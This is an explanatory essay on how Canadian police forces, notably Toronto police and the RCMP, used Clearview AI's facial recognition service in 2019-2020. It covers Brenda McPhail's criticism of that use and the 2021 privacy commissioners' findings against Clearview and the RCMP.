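# Brenda McPhail on Clearview AI and Canadian police use of facial recognition

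## What is Clearview AI, and how did Canadian police come to use it?

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition software, which turns a face in an image into a set of measurements and compares them with those of other faces to find likely matches. Its product searches more than three billion photographs that the company copied from public websites, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, without asking the people in them. Police in Canada had access to it between October 2019 and July 2020, mostly through free trials, and at first neither the public nor the privacy regulators knew. Users included the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which is the national force, and the Toronto Police Service. Several forces denied using Clearview before admitting it.

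Brenda McPhail became one of the main critics of this episode. She directed the privacy, technology and surveillance program of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), an independent rights organisation founded in 1964. VICE's *Police Forces in Canada Are Quietly Adopting Facial Recognition Tech* quoted her in that role in 2020. CCLA's *Facial Fingerprinting* lists her as the association's privacy director in March 2022. By September 2023, Daniel Konikoff was running the program as interim director.

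### How a search works

The fullest technical description is in *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator, wrote it with its counterparts in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, and drew on Clearview's submissions.

Clearview AI does most of its work before any police officer opens the app. Its automated crawler scrapes, or copies in bulk, images of faces from public web pages, along with each image's title, description and source link. Clearview keeps the copies indefinitely. A neural network, a program that has learned from examples to pick out patterns, then converts each face into a vector, a list of 512 data points representing the lines of the face. Clearview stores each vector in its scraped-image database with a link to the picture.

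To identify someone, an officer uploads a photograph, called the probe image. The same network turns the face into a vector, and the software compares it with all the others in the database. The officer then sees a list of thumbnails, closest matches first, each linked to the web page where the crawler found the image. Clearview told the regulators that it held no names, addresses or dates of birth to go with its images, but an officer may still learn a person's name by clicking the link, since the page may be that person's social media profile.

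Clearview did not guarantee that its matches were correct. In a disclaimer that account holders could get on request, the company called its results "indicative and not definitive" and told police to confirm identities by other means. Its staff would not testify in court about how the system worked.

Toronto police already owned a more limited facial recognition system. The main source on both that system and the force's use of Clearview is the Toronto Police Service's *Clearview AI* (2020), an internal review dated 27 March 2020. In 2017 the force completed a privacy impact assessment, a written review of a program's privacy risks and legal compliance. In March 2018 it bought the system from NEC Corporation of America for $451,718 plus annual upkeep. The system compared images from public or private cameras with the force's database of about 1.5 million mugshots. Only six people, all with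 FBI training, could use it, and only in criminal investigations. By the end of May 2019 they had run 2,591 searches. About 60% of those produced a possible match, and about 80% of the possible matches led police to identify an offender.

Both systems compare measurements of faces, so the important difference is who is in the database. People enter the mugshot database when police arrest them, and Clearview's when anyone, including a friend or an employer, puts their picture on an open web page. When Chief Mark Saunders reported on the NEC system to the civilian police board in May 2019, the assurance was that officers compared images only with lawfully obtained arrest photographs. Brian Beamish, then Ontario's information and privacy commissioner, told Global News that his office had found no compliance problem with that program and that he would expect the force to consult him if it planned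 to expand it.

### Toronto, October 2019 to March 2020

Five months after the chief's report, the assurance was no longer true. Detective Constable Amy Davey of the force's Child Exploitation Section attended a Victim Identification Task Force meeting in the Netherlands from 14 to 25 October 2019, where the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security presented Clearview as a way to identify exploited children. While still in the Netherlands, Davey used Clearview to run searches for real Toronto investigations.

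Her section had a free trial by 29 October. That day she told a cyber unit in Intelligence Services about Clearview, and by 31 October the unit's members were using it too. Clearview sent Davey an accuracy test, a "legal verification", testimonials and a price list. The force never bought a licence or signed an agreement with the company.

On 11 December, about six weeks after the trial began, Davey presented Clearview at an internal case conference to about 100 people, including investigators from Sex Crimes, Homicide and Financial Crimes. Registrations rose sharply afterwards. The service had come in through child exploitation work, and colleagues' recommendations had now brought it to murder and fraud detectives. The Toronto Police Service's first recorded outside legal consultation was on 30 January 2020, when Davey and a detective sergeant met Crown attorneys, the province's prosecutors.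 By then the *New York Times* had exposed Clearview in a story on 18 January, and Canadian reporters were asking whether the service was legal.

Senior command heard about the force's use of Clearview AI on 4 February, at a routine management meeting. Saunders learned of it on 5 February and ordered everyone to stop the same day. Later that month the force discovered that nine officers had opened the service or uploaded images after 5 February. Its reviewers found no wilful disobedience, and officers said they had not known about the order. On 6 March the chief's office issued a broader order prohibiting any use of artificial intelligence without prior approval.

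The numbers in the review are larger than the word "trial" suggests:

- Clearview's list showed 145 Toronto accounts. One officer had registered twice, which leaves 144 people.
- Of these, 29 opened an account and did nothing more. The other 115 ran 2,827 searches between them.
- The heaviest users came from Sex Crimes (35 officers), Homicide (26) and Intelligence Services (14). Another 22 worked in field units outside Detective Operations.
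- Fifty-one officers used Clearview for 84 criminal investigations, 25 of which the force said it advanced. The offences ran from homicide and child exploitation to break-ins, drugs and fraud.
- The remaining 64 officers said they had uploaded images only for testing or training.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The account total came from Clearview. The purposes of the searches came from officers, who answered emailed questions from their employer after the chief had shut the trial down. There was little to check most of their answers against. On 30 January the Child Exploitation Section had asked Clearview to delete Toronto's probe images and results within 24 hours of each search, and by the time of the review the company said it had purged the results. Reviewers inspected officers' notes for the 25 investigations they counted as advanced. For the rest, including the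 split between casework and practice, the force relied largely on officers' memories. It estimated that about 54% of the searches were investigative, which leaves roughly 1,300 run for other reasons.

In January, Toronto police told CBC News that they used facial recognition but not Clearview, according to Milénio Stadium's *Toronto police admit using secretive facial recognition technology Clearview AI*. On 13 February they said that some members had been "informally testing this new and evolving technology" since October. Timm and Syed (2020) noted at the time, in *Toronto police admit to using Clearview AI's facial recognition tool*, that this was the first open admission by a Canadian force. The January denial may have been honest, since the chief did not yet know. "Informally testing" is harder to defend as a description of 84 investigations, although the force had begun its internal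 count only a week earlier. The details became public later, when CBC News obtained the review through an access to information request, as ID Tech Wire reported.

Beamish wrote in *Statement on Toronto Police Service Use of Clearview AI Technology* that his office had not known about it either until the force contacted them on 5 February, even though he had previously made clear that police should consult him before using this type of technology. He doubted that using Clearview was acceptable under any circumstances. Press reports had by then named other forces as possible users, and he told them to stop immediately and call his office.

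### The forces around Toronto

Five neighbouring forces also turned out to have had access, and they described it in different ways.

Peel Regional Police, whose territory includes Mississauga, said in an email that they had received a demo "for testing purposes only" and that Chief Nishan Duraiappah had halted it pending a full assessment. The constable who wrote the email could not tell the reporter whether the force had asked its civilian board first, according to The Pointer's *Privacy vs. safety* (2020). The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order MO-4641* (2025), from an access appeal, describes internal Peel emails about setting up and troubleshooting a trial, one member's summary of using it, and a slide deck that Clearview seems to have supplied as promotion. These records fit Peel's account reasonably well, but they don't show whether the member searched for anyone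 in a live case.

York Regional Police first denied using Clearview, then admitted in February 2020 that some officers had used a free trial, as VICE reported. In submissions for the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order MO-4599* (2024), York police said that members had used a 30-day trial to investigate a number of fraud cases, and that reports on this had gone to the chief. The adjudicator read the reports and found that they contained photographs and copies of driver's licences belonging to both victims and suspects.

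The only information on the other three forces comes from what they told reporters. Syed (2020) collected their statements on 21 February in *Privacy watchdogs for Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta launch investigation*. Durham police confirmed that some members had tried Clearview "to see if there was any value in terms of local investigations". Halton police said they had run tests. Hamilton police said members had log-in credentials as part of a trial period but had not used the technology "for any investigative purposes". Hamilton's claim is the narrowest of the five, and there is no public record comparable to York's to check it against. Durham, Halton, Peel and Toronto had all stopped using Clearview by the time MobileSyrup covered Durham's confirmation.

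### The RCMP

In late January 2020, Charlie Angus, a member of Parliament, complained to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) about possible police use of Clearview. He was particularly concerned about Indigenous-led protests. On 29 January, the OPC asked the RCMP whether it used the service. The RCMP said it did not, and promised to complete privacy impact assessments before deploying any facial recognition. The OPC described this exchange in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) and called the RCMP's answer inaccurate.

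The RCMP mostly declined to comment to the press. Someone then stole Clearview's client list. The company admitted the theft on 26 February, and the RCMP admitted the next day that it used Clearview. *RCMP using controversial facial recognition tech from Clearview AI* (Schwartz, 2020) describes the force as having refused to say for nearly a month. The theft is the most likely reason for the timing, since the list included the RCMP and the force could no longer count on its use staying secret.

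The RCMP (2020) said in its 27 February news release that it had "recently started to use and explore" Clearview "in a limited capacity". Its National Child Exploitation Crime Centre had two licences and had used them in 15 cases, which led to the rescue of two children. A few other units had tried the service to see whether it would help criminal investigations. The release did not mention the earlier denials. A Public Safety Canada briefing note, *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2021), later acknowledged that the release contradicted a previous response to the media and attributed that response to an error. The same note dates the Centre's first use to 24 October 2019, so the RCMP had been using Clearview for three months when it told the regulator that it was not using it.

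The RCMP's use of Clearview was also wider than "a few units" suggests. The force had at least 19 accounts, two paid and 17 on trial, at national headquarters and in British Columbia, Alberta, Manitoba and New Brunswick. The OPC later found hundreds of searches, most of which the force could not account for.

The RCMP kept using Clearview after its admission. In March 2020 it limited this use to identifying victims in urgent child sexual exploitation cases and to situations where death or serious injury might be imminent. Clearview says it suspended every other Canadian user that month, which left the RCMP as its last client in the country. On 3 July, while the privacy commissioners were investigating, Clearview announced it was leaving Canada, and the RCMP lost access on 6 July.

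### How many forces, and who said no

Reporters could check police denials against the stolen list. Summarising the reporting on 28 February, Patriquin (2020) wrote in *Dozens of Canadian police forces have used Clearview AI facial recognition* that dozens of Canadian forces had used Clearview and that nine of them had originally denied it. Stevens and Brandusescu (2021), in *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement*, put the number at more than 30 forces, half of them in Ontario, and pointed out that no government body had ever published a list.

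National totals for accounts and searches may be unreliable. Stevens and Brandusescu give 150 accounts and 3,400 searches, but Toronto's 145 accounts and the RCMP's 19 add up to 164. The commissioners' joint investigation reports 48 accounts for police and other organisations across Canada, one of them with thousands of searches. That count probably treats each organisation's trial as one account. If so, the account with thousands of searches is very likely Toronto's.

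The CCLA had also written to police forces across the country to ask whether they had considered or were using Clearview. The Ontario Provincial Police, Edmonton police and Halifax police replied that they had no records matching the inquiry, but news reports then showed that all three had used it. The RCMP and Calgary police asked for more time, and reporters found the answer while the CCLA was waiting. The CCLA contacted three more forces after news stories about them appeared. Eight of the nine forces it contacted had used the service.

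A records clerk could have searched in good faith and still replied "no records" if other forces worked as Toronto's did, with no contract or invoice and officers signing up by email without telling their chief. That kind of explanation did little to reassure the CCLA, which thought the Clearview affair pointed to "a larger crisis in police accountability" over how forces acquire surveillance tools.

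## What did Brenda McPhail object to?

While in her post at the CCLA, McPhail criticised Clearview AI and the police who used it, first in press comments from February 2020 to December 2021, and then on 24 March 2022 before the House of Commons ethics committee, which was studying facial recognition. The committee's official transcript, the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2022), has her fullest account of the problem. Her objections concern public trust, legality, secrecy, anonymity and equality. The equality argument is the most contestable, since it leads her to conclude that fixing the technology's errors could make it more dangerous.

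### Public trust and the law

When Toronto police admitted in February 2020 that officers had been using Clearview, McPhail called it "a remarkable violation of public trust". By then, the force's assurance to its civilian board about arrest photographs and its January denial had both proved untrue. The chief's ignorance excuses him more than it excuses the force, because a chief who doesn't know what his detectives are using can't reliably assure the public about it.

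Details of Toronto's internal review became public in December 2021, and CBC News' *Toronto police used Clearview AI facial recognition software in 84 investigations* quoted McPhail: "When you're enforcing the law, your first obligation is to comply with it." She said this did not seem to have been "top of mind" as word of the tool spread through the force. According to CBC, detectives had asked only their own supervisors and Clearview whether the service was legal and accurate. The Toronto Police Service's reviewers copied a statement from Clearview's website that someone had independently verified its compliance with federal, state and local laws, meaning American laws.

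In the detectives' defence, no Canadian regulator had ruled on Clearview in the autumn of 2019. The commissioners' finding against the company came in February 2021, when McPhail called it "strong and unequivocal", according to The Eyeopener, a Toronto student newspaper. The detectives could not have known how the commissioners would rule, but they could have asked whether using Clearview was lawful, as their own force had done before buying its mugshot system. Toronto police more or less conceded this to the House of Commons ethics committee. "We didn't have a proper assessment process," their witness said of Clearview, according to the transcript.

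McPhail had gone further in June 2021, when she told Macnab (2021), in *RCMP's use of Clearview AI facial-recognition technology violated Privacy Act*, that police may not use a surveillance tool at all if the information behind it "was unlawfully acquired". She argued that otherwise police would have a "loophole" for breaking the laws they enforce, and "potentially malicious actors" would have a reason to gather data illegally and sell it to them. The RCMP disputed this reading of the law. If McPhail is right, neither more careful officers nor better internal policies would have made Clearview acceptable, because neither could change how the company built its database.

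Eric Neubauer, a Toronto defence lawyer, told CBC that investigations that used Clearview could also be open to challenge under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people from unreasonable search. Two Toronto cases based partly on Clearview evidence were before the courts in March 2020. As of December 2021, neither Neubauer nor McPhail had seen a Canadian court scrutinise the software's use.

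### Secrecy

A public assessment of a police tool would normally cover whether police need it for a particular purpose, whether the benefit justifies the intrusion, and whether it is legal. People outside the force can't raise these questions if they don't know the tool exists. The CCLA (2021) said in its 10 June 2021 statement on the RCMP that these questions don't get public answers when police tools are "procured and used in secret".

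McPhail told the committee that she had filed extensive access to information requests about facial recognition, and that getting the records was "like pulling teeth". She said police forces were adopting such tools without telling the public when they bought them, wrote policies for them or began using them, which she called "a real crisis of accountability". When a member from British Columbia asked whether Vancouver police had a facial recognition policy yet, McPhail said she did not know, but she had heard that many forces were waiting to see Toronto's new policy before they wrote their own.

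Police often reply that publicity compromises their methods, and the law partly supports them. Toronto's reviewers noted advice that the force could withhold records of investigations involving Clearview if disclosure would reveal investigative techniques, and could even refuse to confirm or deny that the records existed. Such secrecy is a reasonable way to protect a live case, but the argument for hiding a whole category of tool is weaker. Toronto police published the cost, search totals and success rate of their mugshot system in May 2019, and there is no sign that this stopped the system from working.

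One of McPhail's answers is hard to reconcile with this argument. Matthew Green, a New Democrat member, asked whether she knew of false matches that had harmed innocent people. She knew of none in Canada, which she attributed partly to police forces having been "cautious and measured" in adopting the technology. But if forces use it secretly, as she had just told the committee, a wrongly identified person may never learn that software was involved, so the lack of known Canadian cases is weak evidence of caution.

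### Being unknown in a crowd

McPhail told the committee that people at the CCLA often think of facial recognition as "facial fingerprinting". The association prefers the term because the measurements of a face identify one person, as a fingerprint does. But the CCLA also points out that police can collect a face, unlike a fingerprint, from a distance and without the person knowing.

In *Make the Choice*, its 2020 essay on Clearview, the CCLA argued that unrestricted facial recognition in the streets would mean "the annihilation of anonymity". Companies could follow customers, stalkers could follow victims, and governments could follow protesters, or everyone. The essay calls this a dystopian vision, and Toronto police's use of Clearview fell well short of it. Officers uploaded one probe image at a time, and the company described its product as an "after-the-fact research tool". Following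 people as they move about would also require a network of live cameras.

A milder version of the harm needs only a phone camera. An officer who photographs a stranger at a demonstration can search for the face and may find a social media profile with a name on it. This is why the CCLA compares the technology to carding, the police practice of stopping people who are not under arrest to record who they are. In March 2026 the association made the comparison before the Ontario Court of Appeal, in a case about a man whom police had photographed in public. The CCLA called this "technological carding" because police did not need to ask for his name when they could later use facial recognition on the photo to find it.

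McPhail connected anonymity to particular rights. She argued that people who expect police to identify them may stay away from protests or say less in public, and that everyone in a database like Clearview's becomes part of "a perpetual police lineup", which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. She named Clearview at this point when she spoke, but the same passage in her prepared text, *Oral Submission to the Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2022), mentions the lineup without naming the company.

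Another witness, Françoys Labonté, head of the Computer Research Institute of Montréal, disagreed with McPhail. He said that facial recognition needs no personal information, since it only shows whether a new image matches an old one, and that most Canadians' faces were already online and practically impossible to remove. McPhail answered that a face is some of the most sensitive personal information there is, and that Canadian privacy law treats it as identifying. As for photos already online, the CCLA argues in its essay that someone who posts a photo for friends or employers has not agreed to every other use of it, and that most reputable platforms prohibit bulk scraping for commercial use by third parties.

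McPhail did not object to every use of facial recognition. She said that unlocking a phone with one's face may carry little risk, but that the Liberal Party's use of similar one-to-one matching in its nomination votes was much riskier, because an error there could interfere with democracy. She was less careful when a member asked whether other companies resembled Clearview. She answered that "virtually every" private seller of facial recognition had a similar model, and gave the example of Cadillac Fairview, a shopping mall owner that had analysed faces without consent. Clearview also lacked consent, but Cadillac Fairview was not selling police a search engine for scraped photographs, so the example doesn't show that Clearview's business is typical.

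### Would a more accurate tool be safer?

Several witnesses warned the committee that facial recognition makes more mistakes on some faces than others. McPhail agreed that faulty versions work less well on faces that are Black, brown, Indigenous, Asian, female or young. She added that if someone fixed the technology, "it may become even more dangerous". She said that police already disproportionately surveil "those same people", and that perfect identification could make discrimination against them better targeted.

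Recent tests support her on the errors, up to a point. Britain's measurement institute examined the Cognitec algorithm, which UK police use to search arrest photographs, in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody images, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. For some searches it left the volunteer's own picture out of the database, so any match was false. The software scores each comparison and returns only faces that score above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, false matches were distributed like this:

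| Person searched for | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% |
| White women | 0.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Asian women | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). So McPhail was right about Black, Asian, female and young faces as broad groups, but almost all the errors on Black faces involved women.

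A better algorithm can remove the gap, at least on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that a newer product, tested on the same images, found the right person every time and returned no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds. York and Peel police, in the Toronto area, have contracted Idemia to compare crime scene images with mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian cops contract Idemia facial recognition*. Crime scene images are often less sharp than the test photographs, though. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found higher false match rates for Black people, and Black women in particular, under many kinds of image degradation. As the images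 got worse, the gap in false matches narrowed while the gap in missed matches grew.

McPhail's more original claim is that eliminating errors can make unequal policing worse. Suppose two groups each commit ten similar offences, and police run searches for eight of the offenders in the first group and two in the second. A tool that works half the time identifies four people in the first group and one in the second. A perfect tool identifies eight and two, so the gap doubles from three people to six, even though nobody is falsely accused. The inequality comes from the choice of whom to search for, which accuracy doesn't affect.

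The laboratory's Cognitec report gives some evidence that this choice matters in practice. Its analysts recalculated who would appear as the top false match if the people police searched for resembled the national population, and then if they resembled people under arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, the share who were Black men rose from 5% to 16% with no change to the software, while the share who were Black women fell from 15% to 9%. Women account for only about 15% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. The analysts concluded that the mix of people searched for "can have a larger effect on equitability than algorithmic bias". McPhail's phrase "same people" is therefore too simple, at least in Britain, where policing falls hardest on Black men but this algorithm's errors fall hardest on Black women. She gave the committee no Canadian figures.

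Weak evidence also suggests that a system can be biased by working better on a heavily policed group. Essex police paused their live facial recognition cameras after a study found racial bias, and Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* gives overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause. In a separate National Physical Laboratory test of the same technology, Black men were the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least, but the difference was not statistically significant.

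I think the argument holds in a weaker form than McPhail gave it. Accuracy does not make policing fair, and it can make existing unfairness worse, especially where police have wide discretion, as with minor offences or protests. But accuracy does protect people from false matches, which can do serious harm. McPhail told the committee about a Mr. Williams, a Black American whom police handcuffed and dragged from his home in front of his children after a false match. By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union knew of 15 such misidentifications in the United States, according to Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error*. A more accurate tool would probably have prevented some of them. Whether it would be more dangerous overall depends on how much more police would use it, and on whom.

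An accuracy standard alone would not answer McPhail's objection. Alex LaPlante of Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, told the committee that the best systems reach 99.9% accuracy and perform consistently across groups, and she recommended testing and monitoring. She also wanted limits on the purposes for which anyone could use the technology, and McPhail's argument shows that those limits are necessary.

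Even the accuracy part is difficult to enforce, because police can change the match threshold. British police leaders raised theirs to reduce bias in the Cognitec system, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* found that the stricter setting had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that trained staff check every match as a safeguard and that the government has bought a replacement algorithm. But the Home Office says changes to the new system's settings will also be a matter of "operational policy" for the police. A standard that certifies the software but lets its users set the threshold would not have prevented the British reversal.

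### The case for the police, and her reply

The best argument for Clearview is that it can help police identify victims of child sexual abuse, which is the work that brought it to Toronto. Investigators who find images of abuse often don't know who the child is, and a mugshot database is almost useless for finding out. Clearview's database may well contain photos of the child, and a name can lead police to a child who is still being abused.

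Toronto's reviewers credited Clearview with advancing 25 of 84 investigations and identifying ten victims of child sexual abuse, one victim of self-exploitation and one of human trafficking. CBC, summarizing the review, also listed four suspects and two witnesses whom police identified or located. One of the 25 investigations was into a homicide and ended in an arrest. The RCMP credited Clearview with helping to rescue two children. If even a few of these children would otherwise have gone unidentified, that is a large benefit.

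The figures can't show how many cases would have advanced without the search. The count of "advanced" cases comes from officers' survey answers, and the notes that reviewers checked can confirm that a search helped, but not that other methods would have failed. "Identified" also doesn't always mean rescued. In two child exploitation cases, police had already made arrests, and the search let an investigator mark the images as identified in INTERPOL's database, which is useful but less urgent than finding a child in danger.

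More than half of the officers who ran searches said they were only testing or training. Of the searches, 31% were for suspects and 20% were for victims. The RCMP's share for victims was lower. Macnab reported from the federal commissioner's findings that only about 6% of its searches appeared to concern child victims of online sexual abuse.

McPhail told the committee that some witnesses would describe the technology's benefits and others dire consequences, and that "both sides of the debate are valid". She argued that Parliament and the public should first decide whether any uses are acceptable and then what safeguards they need, with a moratorium, or temporary halt, in the meantime. She wanted it above all for police and national security agencies, whose mistakes are "literally life-altering". When Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal member, doubted that a moratorium would work on such a widespread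 technology, McPhail answered that imperfect compliance was no reason not to try. The CCLA's essay states more bluntly that respecting rights sometimes makes investigations less efficient and that a free society has accepted this.

This leaves out any child whom police could identify by using facial recognition during the moratorium. McPhail offered the committee no exception for child exploitation cases, and no member asked her about one before a motion on pandemic spending took up the rest of the meeting. Her other arguments do give reasons to distrust such an exception. In Toronto, police use of Clearview spread from child exploitation work to fraud and drug cases within months. An exception could also limit only who searches Clearview's database and why, because the database has to hold everyone's face to find one child's.

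The spread happened without any rules, though, so it doesn't show that a strict exception would fail. Parliament could require a judge's approval for each search and restrict access to a few trained officers, as Toronto did with its mugshot system. It could also require a lawfully built database. Clearview would still fail McPhail's test of legality under those rules, even if it were the only tool that could identify a particular child. She did not tell the committee whether she would accept that result.

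## What did the privacy commissioners find, and why did the RCMP disagree?

Canadian privacy regulators published two findings about Clearview in 2021. In February, four commissioners found that the company had broken the privacy laws that apply to businesses. In June, the OPC, acting alone, found that the RCMP had broken the law that applies to federal institutions. Clearview argued that it did not need anyone's consent, and the RCMP argued that it did not have to check whether Clearview was right about that.

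| | February 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Federal, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners | Federal commissioner alone |
| Target | Clearview AI | The RCMP |
| Law | Federal and provincial private-sector privacy laws | The federal Privacy Act |
| Finding | Clearview collected faces without consent and for an inappropriate purpose | The RCMP collected personal information from a supplier that had gathered it unlawfully |

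Neither finding covers the police forces in and around Toronto, although Toronto officers ran more than five times as many searches as the RCMP did. The Privacy Act applies only to federal institutions, while municipal police in Ontario fall under provincial law and the provincial commissioner. In early 2020 Beamish, then the provincial commissioner, issued a warning and promised to re-examine Toronto's use of facial recognition, but he did not make a ruling. His office's later orders on York and Peel police decided whether those forces had to release records. The office does not appear to have published a finding on whether any Toronto-area force broke the law by using Clearview.

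### February 2021: the case against Clearview

The commissioners dated their report 2 February and announced it the next day in *Clearview AI’s Unlawful Practices Represented Mass Surveillance of Canadians, Commissioners Say* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2021). They applied the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for private companies, and its counterparts in the three provinces.

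Under these laws, a company needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose personal information, unless an exception applies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts held that Clearview needed express consent, because facial measurements are especially sensitive and people who post photos don't expect a company to use them for identification. They also treated creating each vector as a separate collection of personal information, so permission to copy a picture would not have been enough. Clearview admitted that it had not asked anyone for consent.

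Clearview relied on PIPEDA's exception for "publicly available" information, which covers only the kinds of information listed in the regulations. The list includes a "publication, including a magazine, book or newspaper, in printed or electronic form", and Clearview argued that public blogs, social media and all other public websites were publications too.

The commissioners answered that courts give privacy laws near-constitutional status and read exceptions to them narrowly, whereas Clearview's reading would exempt almost everything on the open internet. They also thought a social media page was different from a magazine because the page's owner can change, hide or delete it. Even for a real publication, the exception applies only if the person shown supplied the information, and a crawler that copies faces in bulk inevitably picks up many photos that someone else uploaded.

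The point about photos uploaded by other people is hard to rebut under any definition of "publication", but it doesn't apply to photos people posted of themselves. For those, the federal finding depends on what "publication" means, and Clearview's reading of a phrase that includes "electronic form" is not absurd. The company also argued that a narrow reading would violate freedom of expression, and court challenges followed. Quebec's finding depends less on this dispute because its law exempts only information that another law makes public, so Clearview had to argue that a wider exception was implied.

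Even consent would not have made Clearview's practices lawful, because PIPEDA and the provincial laws also require a business to have a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate or legitimate. Clearview said its purpose was to help police, and it compared the harm of a face search to that of a Google search for someone's name. The commissioners considered the real purpose commercial. In their view, Clearview was carrying out mass identification and surveillance for reasons unrelated to why people had posted the images, and often to those people's detriment. Most of those people would never have anything to do with a crime. Police have broad powers to collect information, within limits set by the Charter, but a company does not acquire those powers by selling to police.

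The second finding rests partly on the first, because the commissioners counted the lack of consent as one reason the purpose was inappropriate. Their other reasons would still apply if Clearview won the argument about publications.

Late in the investigation, Clearview also argued that Canadian law did not apply to it because it operated in the United States. The commissioners pointed out that it had marketed itself to Canadian police and had almost certainly scraped millions of images of Canadians. They recommended that Clearview stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting Canadians' images and delete those it held. Clearview rejected the findings. It was "prepared to consider" staying out of Canada for two more years, and suggested that the commissioners suspend the investigation and not publish their report.

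McPhail welcomed the finding, and the CCLA later called the report "scathing". The CCLA then waited for the OPC's second investigation to learn how the RCMP had decided to use such a tool and why no internal analysis had identified a problem.

### June 2021: the case against the RCMP

The RCMP had done no such analysis. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the RCMP began to consider a legal assessment only on 6 February 2020, months after buying its licences. By the time it lost access to Clearview that July, it had completed only a checklist for deciding whether it needed a privacy impact assessment.

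The OPC's legal argument has four steps:

1. Section 4 of the Privacy Act bars a federal institution from collecting personal information unless it "relates directly to an operating program or activity of the institution".
2. An operating program must be lawful. Investigating crime is one of the RCMP's programs, but only when the force does it within its legal authority.
3. Clearview collected its images unlawfully, as the four commissioners had found in February.
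4. When the RCMP collected those images from Clearview, it was therefore acting outside its operating programs, in breach of section 4.

The RCMP replied that section 4 does not expressly require it to confirm that a private supplier has collected information legally. It called such a duty unreasonable because it has no expertise in PIPEDA or in other organisations' legal obligations. It thought it had been reasonable to rely on Clearview's assurance that the images were publicly available. It conceded that "apparent unlawfulness" by a supplier could affect its right to collect, but said there was none here.

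The weakest point is the move to step 4. Few people would dispute that police programs must be lawful, but step 2 concerns what the police themselves do, while step 4 counts the supplier's lawbreaking against them. Section 4 does not mention suppliers. The OPC includes them for a policy reason, which is that government institutions could otherwise pursue their mandates while rewarding companies that collect information illegally. This is close to McPhail's "loophole" argument. It is a good reason to have such a rule, but it is less clear that Parliament had already enacted one.

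Another problem is that a broad version of the rule would stop police from accepting information from people who obtained it improperly, as they sometimes do when, for example, an informant hands over a stolen ledger. The OPC probably meant something narrower, since it wrote of a "third party agent" and of contracts with private companies, but section 4 doesn't contain those limits either.

Step 3 can also be challenged. If a court decided that Clearview had complied with Canadian law, the June finding would lose its basis.

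The RCMP's position has problems of its own. A duty to make reasonable checks is much lighter than the duty the RCMP described, which was to "conclusively confirm" a supplier's legal authority. The RCMP's concession about apparent unlawfulness also weakens its position. An investigator might have taken Clearview's word in October 2019. By March 2020 the press had exposed the scraping and four regulators were investigating it, yet the RCMP kept using the service, within limits, until July.

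The OPC also criticised the RCMP on grounds that did not depend on Clearview's conduct. Under the common law, a police action that interferes with liberty or privacy must fall within a police duty and be reasonably necessary to carry it out. Courts weigh the importance of the duty, the need for the interference and its extent. The OPC considered a search through billions of images of innocent people "a major and substantial intrusion", and faulted the RCMP for not considering these common law limits. But it did not rule on whether the searches violated the Charter, and its finding rests on the argument about Clearview's conduct as supplier.

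This helps explain why Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, asked Parliament to change the law. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *RCMP’s use of Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology violated Privacy Act* (2021), he called for an amendment to "clarify" that federal institutions must ensure their suppliers have acted lawfully. The word "clarify" implies that the duty already existed, but the RCMP had rejected that reading, and an explicit duty would have settled the dispute. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada following an investigation* (2021), Therrien also described a wider gap that arises when public bodies work with private companies, because each is governed by a separate law. He wanted both laws to share common principles, including necessity and proportionality.

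### 78 uses or 521 searches?

In May 2020 the RCMP told the OPC that it had used Clearview 78 times: 19 times to identify victims, 14 to try to locate a suspect who was evading police, and 45 as tests. But Clearview's records showed 521 searches, 33 from accounts labelled for victim identification and 488 from accounts labelled only "Royal Canadian Mounted Police".

The OPC's percentages follow from these figures. The 33 searches from victim identification accounts are about 6% of the 521 searches. If each of the 78 reported uses was one search, the RCMP had accounted for 15% of the total and left 443 searches, or 85%, unexplained.

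The RCMP objected that one use could involve several searches. Its specialists might search for the same child with photos taken at different ages, from different angles or in different light. The RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) said the numbers differed because Clearview had tracked searches while the RCMP had tracked investigative files.

This must be true to some extent, so 85% may be too high. But it works best for the victim identification searches, which need the least explaining. If the 19 victim identification uses produced the 33 searches from the victim identification accounts, they averaged fewer than two searches each. The other 59 uses would then have to account for 488 searches, an average of more than eight each. Forty-five of those 59 were tests, which are not investigative files and did not involve looking for a child. Some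 victim searches may have come from the other accounts, which would narrow the gap, but the RCMP had no records showing this.

The OPC accepted that the 521 searches could "conceivably" belong to the 78 uses, but said that this possibility did not account for them. It also noted that the RCMP still had full access to Clearview when it gave the lower number. The 85% figure therefore measures missing records and does not prove misuse, though the OPC could not confidently say that the searches were even for professional purposes.

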